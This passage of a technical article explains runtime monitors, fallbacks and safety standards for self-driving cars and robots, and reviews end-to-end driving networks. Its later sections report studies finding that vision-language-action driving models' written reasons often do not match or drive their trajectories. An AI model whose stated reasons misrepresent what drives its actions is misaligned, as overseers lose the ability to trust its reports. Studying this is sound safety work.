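| 3.9 m | 0 | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

A switch would leave the network free until shortly before the last row and then brake fully. Hobbs and colleagues note that a filter's output changes smoothly, but that filters are more complex and generally need more computing power. But Jäger and colleagues describe how, near the edge, small fluctuations in the measured state can turn the filter's limits on and off, so that the commands jump back and forth and wear out the actuators. Both can be right, since the smoothness depends on clean measurements. For many machines, the filter also has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every period. This may take too long, or the problem may have no solution if several limits conflict.

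Some designs mix the neural network's commands with those of the verified controller, and give the verified controller more weight as danger grows. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, their commands can cancel out and leave the vehicle heading for the obstacle. An averaged path can lead into the broken-down van for the same reason.

### What a monitor can check at each level

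At the lowest levels, a monitor can work almost entirely from the machine's own measurements. At higher levels, it has more time but also needs more information about the surroundings and the purpose of the trip.

| Level | What a monitor can check | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Motor control | Size and speed of command changes, stability | The machine's own motion |
| Path tracking | Deviation from the planned path | The path and the machine's position |
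| Trajectory planning | Collisions and safe distances | Obstacles and how they may move |
| Manoeuvre decision | Traffic rules | Signs, signals and types of road user |
| Route and task planning | Closures, energy, hazards on the way | The map and the purpose of the trip |

*Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Heydari Shahna and Mattila, 2025) presents a two-stage fallback for motor control in a 6,000-kilogram wheeled robot. A small network for each side of the robot turns the desired wheel speed into a motor command. A monitor compares the measured speed with the desired one. The permitted error starts at 4 centimetres per second and shrinks to 2.

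If the error exceeds this limit, an adaptive controller takes over for the rest of the session. It is less precise, but it corrects more strongly as the error approaches a second, wider limit, which settles at 4 centimetres per second. If the error exceeds the second limit, the robot shuts down.

In the test, the researchers raised the motor commands by 15% while the robot was following an S-shaped path. The error exceeded the network's limit, and the adaptive controller took over and kept it within the wider limit. The disturbance was modest, because the left wheels were turning at only about 0.15 metres per second. A 15% increase adds about 2.3 centimetres per second, just outside the network's limit. The network could not have corrected this, because its only input is the desired speed. No shutdown occurred in the reported experiments, so they did not test the last stage. Shutting down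 suits a slow wheeled machine much better than a drone or a walking biped, which have no immediate safe state.

**Trajectory planning.** A monitor at this level can check a planned path against the obstacles before the car follows it. To decide how much distance is enough, it can use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. For a car following another, the minimum distance is

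d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates at a during that time and then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at b_f at most.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_r = 4 and b_f = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is 40 metres. If we assume that the front car will never brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, the minimum distance falls to 15 metres. A monitor can enforce the formula exactly and still permit a crash if the front car brakes harder than the engineers assumed.

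*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that keeps checking after it accepts a path. If the planner's proposals fail, the system looks for a recovery trajectory, verifies it and passes it to the tracking controller. Simpler checks run during the manoeuvre and can interrupt it when a hazard appears. If no trajectory passes, the car brakes cautiously. This braking does not have to pass the same verification, so the system has the least assurance when every other option has failed.

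**Manoeuvre decision.** Programmers can write many traffic rules as conditions that a monitor checks, for example that a car must not pass a school bus whose stop arm is out. In the Waymo recall over school buses, the cars had detected the buses, so a separate check of this rule might have prevented the illegal passes. But rules can conflict. Waymo's cars also had a rule against holding up buses, and a car may have to cross a solid line to get around an obstruction. The monitor therefore needs a ranking of the rules, and the original Waymo fault was similar to a wrong ranking.

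**Route and task planning.** Planning at this level usually leaves time for simulation and human review, as with the waypoints that Claude wrote for the Perseverance rover. Automatic checks are also possible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a monitor that predicts whether a car can still complete its mission, which includes reaching certain checkpoints. Most of the remaining failures happened after the monitor had detected the problem and activated the fallback, which could not recover in dense traffic or when checkpoints were awkwardly placed. Earlier warnings or a stronger fallback would have helped more than better detection.

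### How limits pass between levels

A planner can check that its path avoids all obstacles, but the machine will not follow the path exactly. Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, show how to calculate the margin that the planner has to leave. Their method has three steps:

1. They design a tracking controller and calculate a bound ε on the distance between the machine and the plan. In their example, ε is proportional to the strongest acceleration the planner may request.
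2. They shrink the area in which the planner may operate by ε on every side.
3. They also restrict the planner's requests, so that the actuators always have enough strength left to correct deviations.

The method was tested on a simulated robot in a maze with corridors at least 0.75 units wide. The planner's model allowed acceleration to change instantly, but the robot could change it only gradually. When the planner did not account for this difference, its path stayed clear of the walls but the robot entered the forbidden area.

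When the tracking controller updated twice a second, ε was 0.23. This left the planner a strip 0.75 − 2 × 0.23 = 0.29 units wide in the narrowest corridor, and the robot reached its goal safely. At one update a second, ε rose to 0.83, more than the width of the corridor, and no permissible path remained. A slower low-level controller can make a task impossible for the planner, even if the planner is unchanged.

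The same bound can serve as a threshold for a monitor at the path-tracking level. If the robot is more than ε from its plan, the planner's proof that the path is safe no longer applies, and the monitor should warn the planner. The mathematics covers only linear machines without outside disturbances, and it guarantees a safe position only at the moments when the planner updates, although the simulated robot stayed in the safe area throughout.

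### Different protection for perception and control

Monitors that check behaviour can miss hardware faults until the machine has started to move wrongly. Wan and colleagues compared ways to catch bit flips inside the computer. Their scheme, VAP (Vulnerability-Adaptive Protection), uses a different method for each part of the driving program.

For perception and localisation, a software check compares each output with the previous ones. If a value jumps implausibly, the program repeats the calculation or uses an average of recent values. For planning and control, two processors run the same calculation, and the program repeats it from a stored starting point if the results differ.

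| Protection in Autoware | Computing delay | Distance needed to avoid an obstacle | Extra energy for computing | Injected errors that changed the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 ms | 5.00 m | — | 46.5% |
| Software check everywhere | 245 ms | 5.47 m | 33% | 24.2% |
| Every calculation twice on one computer | 347 ms | 6.05 m | 75% | 11.7% |
| Three complete computers | 164 ms | 5.00 m | 170% | 0% |
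| Stored restart points everywhere | 610 ms | 7.56 m | 92% | 0% |
| VAP | 173 ms | 5.05 m | 4% | 0% |

The software check works badly for control because a correct command can also change suddenly. When a car has to brake for a child, an average of the last few commands is the wrong output. In the last component before the vehicle, 97.3% of the check's failures to protect the output were false alarms. Duplicating the hardware avoids this problem and adds little overhead, because planning and control account for only 37 of the 164 milliseconds. Perception output changes more gradually from frame to frame, and running the software check on perception and localisation adds only 9 milliseconds.

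The result of 0% covers only the bit flips that the researchers injected, not functional insufficiencies, which a second processor would simply repeat.

### How a simple monitor can carry the strict requirement

Safety standards give developers a reason to pair a complex controller with a simple monitor. A steering or braking function may need ASIL D, the strictest level of ISO 26262, which developers can hardly meet with a large network whose behaviour comes from training. The standard lets them split the requirement between two components if the components are sufficiently independent and each can meet the safety goal alone.

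If we count ordinary quality management as 0 and ASIL A to D as 1 to 4, the levels of the two parts must add up to the original level. ASIL D can be split into B plus B, C plus A, or D plus ordinary quality management. With the last option, the monitor and its fallback must meet ASIL D, and the network needs only ordinary quality management.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, this saves work because the monitor has to ensure only safety, while the network also has to be quick, comfortable and efficient. Proving that the monitor works does not get harder as the network grows, and developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor. Heydari Shahna and Mattila's robot follows a related technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which describes monitors that detect unsafe behaviour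 by an AI component and hand control to a conventional controller.

The hard part is keeping the monitor independent of the faults it guards against. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If a fault in the shared operating system crashes the switch or the verified controller, the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers can put the monitor on its own processor, but the information it uses must also meet the strict requirement. A braking monitor at ASIL D needs equally dependable distances to obstacles, and in most self-driving cars these come from a neural network.

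### When stopping is the wrong fallback

A driverless car usually falls back on a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over or stopping in its lane. The manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, which the engineering body SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that this condition is not necessarily a safe state, because the remaining risk may still be unacceptable.

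*When Stopping Fails* (2026) notes that using a stop as the fallback relies on the assumption that less motion means less risk. This is usually true in the first seconds after a fault, but it is less certain if the car then stands in a motorway lane or blocks a fire engine. *Automated vehicles* (2026) adds that a stop on the hard shoulder can become dangerous when the traffic changes, and that an operator may then have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. One remedy it proposes is to plan routes that avoid roads where the car could not stop with acceptable risk, even if it can drive well on them.

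The right fallback manoeuvre depends on which parts of the vehicle still work. A car that has lost its side cameras can brake in its lane but should not cross another lane to reach the shoulder. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research in which safety after a fault depended on both the timing of the manoeuvre and how the vehicle stopped. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was carrying out a fallback manoeuvre, but it should have stayed where it was.

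### Errors that pass the check

A monitor compares an output with specified limits, so it cannot detect a wrong goal that stays within them. A robotaxi driving to the wrong address can keep a safe distance from other vehicles, obey the traffic rules and have enough charge, all while its monitors work correctly. Detecting the error requires comparing the destination with the one the passenger wanted, and often only the passenger can do that.

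A shared perception error can defeat both the monitor and the fallback, as *Physical AI* warns. Suppose the braking monitor receives distances that are 20% too long. It switches to the fallback when the obstacle appears to be 4.8 metres away, but the true distance is 4.0 metres, and the test vehicle hits the obstacle at about 9 km/h. If perception misses the obstacle, the monitor never switches and the vehicle hits it at 20 km/h.

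Errors that mislead both a planner and its monitor quickly come to account for most of the risk. If a planner produces a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses one dangerous path in 10,000, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million hours, provided the two fail independently. But if 1% of the dangerous paths come from a perception error that also misleads the monitor, one gets through about every 100,000 hours. Improving the monitor's calculations hardly changes that rate, so giving it a separate radar would help more.

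False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A check that runs ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks will trigger a needless fallback about every 28 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, that is 36 an hour, and some of them will involve hard braking in front of other traffic. Requiring two alarms in a row would remove most of the random ones, but the test vehicle would travel another 0.56 metres before the fallback began.

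The developers of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system required it first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and only third to prevent collisions. It does not activate during landing or refuelling. It also stays off when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull toward the ground. Engineers asked pilots to dive toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and concluded from these flights that an automatic recovery should begin less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

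## Networks that cover several levels at once

The levels are easy to tell apart when each has its own program, but a single neural network can now turn camera images into a trajectory, or even into motor commands, without a separate step for choosing a manoeuvre. Its faults differ in how long they last and how quickly they do harm, so sorting them by level is still useful, even when no separate component caused them.

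### From ALVINN to PilotNet

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a small network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989. The network received a camera image of 30 by 32 points and coarse distance measurements from a laser. Each of its 45 steering outputs stood for one curvature, from a sharp left turn to a sharp right, and the van followed the curvature whose output was highest. After training on 1,200 artificial road images, the network drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. A classical vision program drove the same course with similar accuracy at twice the speed, but on a faster computer. Training the network took half an hour, while the classical programs had taken many months to develop and tune.

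At a fork, ALVINN's output could swing back and forth between the directions of the two branches. Either direction would have been a reasonable steering command, but the output did not always stay with one branch. Choosing a branch and keeping to it is a manoeuvre decision, although the network had no output for manoeuvres.

The chipmaker NVIDIA later brought the approach to public roads with PilotNet. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe the network, which had 250,000 weights and turned the image from one camera into a curvature 30 times a second. They trained it only on recordings in which the driver stayed in lane, so it never had to choose a lane or a turn. The car's adaptive cruise control handled the speed. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. If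 each intervention took 6 seconds, as the engineers assumed in their simulations, a person had to step in about every five minutes.

By 2020, PilotNet's output had moved up a level. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that outputs lane boundaries and a trajectory, which a separate control system follows. The best version drove about 500 kilometres on highways between human takeovers. The roads had also changed, as had much else about the network, so the improvement cannot be credited to the new output.

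### What current networks output

Many driving networks still stop at the trajectory. One example is Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models from NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model first generates a short reason for its next manoeuvre, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. It then outputs 64 pairs of acceleration a and curvature κ, spaced 0.1 seconds apart. Simple equations of motion turn them into speeds v and headings θ:

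v_{i+1} = v_i + a_i·Δt

θ_{i+1} = θ_i + κ_i·v_i·Δt + ½·κ_i·a_i·Δt²

These determine a series of positions, which form the car's planned path for the next 6.4 seconds. In road tests, the whole calculation took 99 milliseconds, fast enough for about ten new plans a second. The car's classical low-level controllers smooth the path and follow it.

NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, last updated in August 2026, describes the newest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion weights and runs in data centres. Developers use it to train smaller networks that can run in a car. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with such networks around the end of 2026.

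Similar models control robot arms. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, that output a short series of actions at a time, eight for OpenVLA-OFT. The rate of these actions depends on the robot, and fast joint controllers usually carry out the movements. Helix 02 also covers a lower level, because its networks compute the actuator commands, 1,000 times a second.

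A classical manoeuvre program holds its decision for seconds, whereas a network that recomputes everything at once, such as Alpamayo, could switch from stopping to driving on with every new plan. A wrong manoeuvre still lasts as long as the network misjudges the scene. Unless the developers add some form of memory, nothing keeps a correct decision in force either, which was ALVINN's problem at the fork.

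### Sorting faults by the quantity that is wrong

A workable test is to ask which quantity was wrong, whatever part of the software produced it. The questions run from the top down:

1. Was the goal right, such as the destination or the object to fetch?
2. Given that goal, was the manoeuvre right, such as stopping or overtaking?
3. Given that manoeuvre, were the path and speed right?
4. Given that path, did the forces and torques keep the machine on it?

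The fault belongs to the level where the answer is first no. For a car, the earlier formula that separated tracking errors from planning errors can be extended to show this:

x − x* = (x − r) + (r − r_m) + (r_m − x*)

Here x is the car's position and r is its planned position. The position r_m is where a good plan for the current manoeuvre would have put the car, and x* is where a good plan for the right manoeuvre would have put it.

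Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes smoothly, at 2 metres per second squared, for a red light that does not exist. It should have kept its speed and covered 41.7 metres in the first three seconds. Perfectly executed braking would have taken it 32.7 metres in that time. If the planned distance was 32.9 metres and the car covered 33.0, tracking accounts for 0.1 metres of the deviation, the path for 0.2 and the manoeuvre for −9.0. The fault therefore belongs to manoeuvre decision, even if the network's only outputs were accelerations and curvatures. The cause is probably in perception, which is not a control level.

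*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) classes "phantom braking" and sudden swerves as erratic control, and attributes them to misread signs and nonexistent objects. That description suits a sudden jolt better than this stop, which takes seven seconds and about 70 successive plans. If the network braked for only 0.3 seconds, the car would lose about 2 km/h and would hardly have begun to stop. The error would be a brief dip in speed, which belongs to trajectory planning. The same misreading can thus cause faults at different levels, depending on how long it lasts.

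Suppose someone asks a robot for a mug, and it cleanly picks up the glass next to the mug instead. A score based on movements alone would show a large error, because nearly every movement differs from a recording of the correct task. But the same movements would have been correct if the person had asked for the glass. The fault belongs to task planning because the goal was wrong, even though the network has no separate output for its goal.

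The result alone does not show whether the goal or the path was wrong. The hand might have headed for the mug, drifted 8 centimetres to the side at the end and closed around the glass, in which case the goal was right and the path was wrong. A recording of the whole movement can usually show which was wrong, because it shows where the hand was heading early on. The kitchen robot that delivered a knife after its monitor's instruction specified a peeler is a mixed case. If the hand went for the knife from the start, the error counts as a task-planning fault under the test, even though it arose in the controlling network and not in the monitor's instruction.

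Applying the test requires knowing the right goal and manoeuvre. The test identifies the level at which a fault has its effect but not the cause, so to repair the false stop, developers also need to find out what in the camera image triggered it.

### What developers lose and gain without interfaces

When components are separate, a monitor can read the intermediate results that pass between them, and an investigator can later find those results in the records. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could list every label that Uber's software had given the pedestrian, because classification was a separate output. Investigators could identify the fault from that list, and Uber could change the part responsible. If the car had used a single network that recorded only images and trajectories, investigators would have seen that it did not slow down but learned little about why.

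Even the parts inside such a network are hard to tell apart. Bojarski and colleagues intended the last layers of the 2016 PilotNet to act as the steering controller, but they noted that, after joint training, the layers that detect the road could not be cleanly separated from those that steer. Some specialisation remains, however, since Gao and colleagues found that the most damaging weight faults concentrate in the parts that generate actions.

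The case for removing interfaces is that they discard information. A lane detector that passes on only two lines leaves out everything else about the road. Bojarski and colleagues describe a highway bridge near their office where repeated patching had made the visual cues unclear, so hand-written rules that could follow one stretch would probably fail 50 metres further on. The Tempe crash also supports this argument, since Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions.

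The other gain comes from joint training, which adjusts every part of the network to improve the final output. A lane detector trained separately learns to find lanes, including details that make no difference to the steering. PilotNet's developers expected joint training to give better driving with smaller networks, but they did not test it against a modular system with the same data and sensors. Song and colleagues provide better evidence, because removing the planned trajectory helped in their experiments, but they studied racing drones. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that end-to-end driving remains fragile in rare and dangerous situations, for which training data are scarce.

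### Intermediate outputs

Developers have responded by recovering some of the lost information. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017), from NVIDIA, presented a method that finds the parts of an image with the most influence on PilotNet's steering. These included lane markings, road edges, other cars and bushes beside the road, which engineers might not have thought to write rules for. For the false red light, such a method might point to a reflection in a shop window, but it would not show whether the network had treated the reflection as a traffic light or as a car's brake lights.

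Alpamayo 2 Super has more explicit outputs. According to NVIDIA, it can produce a written reason along with the trajectory, a "meta-action" such as yielding or changing lanes, and answers to questions, linked to regions of the camera image. A classical planner can take the meta-action as input, which restores the interface between manoeuvre decision and trajectory planning. NVIDIA also proposes using the written reasons to diagnose whether a failure came from perception, reasoning or action generation, but this works only if they reflect how the model chose its driving action.

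### Whether stated reasons match the driving

If a network's written reason normally matches its trajectory, a monitor can compare the two and flag disagreements. The reason is also evidence of what caused the trajectory if the trajectory depends on it. The two may match without this dependence, because the network may derive them separately from the same images.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's text affects its trajectory and whether the two agree. To measure the effect, they changed the text, left the images alone and recorded how far the trajectory moved. They subtracted the shift caused by a harmless rewording and divided the result by the shift caused by blanking the cameras. To measure agreement, they counted how often the trajectory ended on the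 side, left or right, that the unedited text had announced. The table shows results for three of the four models on the same set of recorded drives.

| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of rewriting the decision | Trajectory went to the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its driving, but its trajectory depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text meant. For the fourth model, ORION, changing the stated decision had no more effect than rewording it. Alpamayo 1.5 responded most to the text's content, but its trajectories went to the stated side no more often than chance.

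Both results need some caution. When the text says that the road is clear but the images show a pedestrian, a safe network should give more weight to the images. If false text has little effect, that is therefore evidence that the text doesn't explain the driving, but not that the driving is unsafe. The coin-toss result probably exaggerates the mismatch, because many of Alpamayo's stated moves are small nudges within a lane. At 15 metres per second on a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car following the road moves about 9 metres to the left in 6.4 seconds, so it would still end up on the left after a nudge of half a metre to the right.

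Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, took the road into account. They judged 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand, in simulations built from real drives. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they cited something the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Reasons for keeping the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes in only 16 of 42. Among the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the trajectory:

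| Reliable reasons | Pairs | Unsafe trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory matched the reason | 74 | 2 |
| Trajectory did not match | 26 | 7 |

A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although most mismatched trajectories were safe. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes to cover many situations, so the rates do not apply to ordinary driving, and nine unsafe trajectories is a small sample. They also built automatic monitors that use a language model to compare the reason with the trajectory. Adding the car's position relative to its lane improved the results for all four language models they tried, because a bend can otherwise look like a lane change, but false alarms remained common.

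Other studies disagree about how much the text matters. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that removing it left the trajectories of two driving models nearly unchanged, and concluded that such models produce reasons alongside the trajectory instead of deriving the trajectory from them. VLADriveBench, which Yu and colleagues cite, found that the text shapes the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of ORION. That agrees with the results of the edits by Manalu and colleagues, so part of the disagreement probably comes from real differences between models.

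Training can strengthen the link between a model's written reasons and its actions. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning with a reward for agreement made the two 37% more consistent. Alpamayo 1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, but a quarter of its reliable reasons still did not match its actions. For now, the written reason is one clue to the level where a fault occurred, and developers have to check it against the scene and the recorded motion.

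### Separate safety checks

Rewards for agreement make a mismatch less likely but do not rule it out. According to the overview in *Commit2Drive* (2026), guaranteed limits still come mainly from rule-based programs outside the network. NVIDIA's full driving system likewise combines Alpamayo with a policy and safety evaluator and classical driving tools, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*.

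A monitor can check a planned trajectory against safety rules, such as those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, without access to the network's inner workings. If the network outputs motor commands directly, the monitor can check only the next few milliseconds of motion, unless it predicts where those commands will lead.

A distance check would reject a path into a parked lorry but accept the smooth stop at the false red light, since stopping keeps the car well clear of everything ahead. To catch that fault, the monitor needs separate information about the light, such as a map showing no signal there. A map would not help if the signal exists and the network mistakes green for red.
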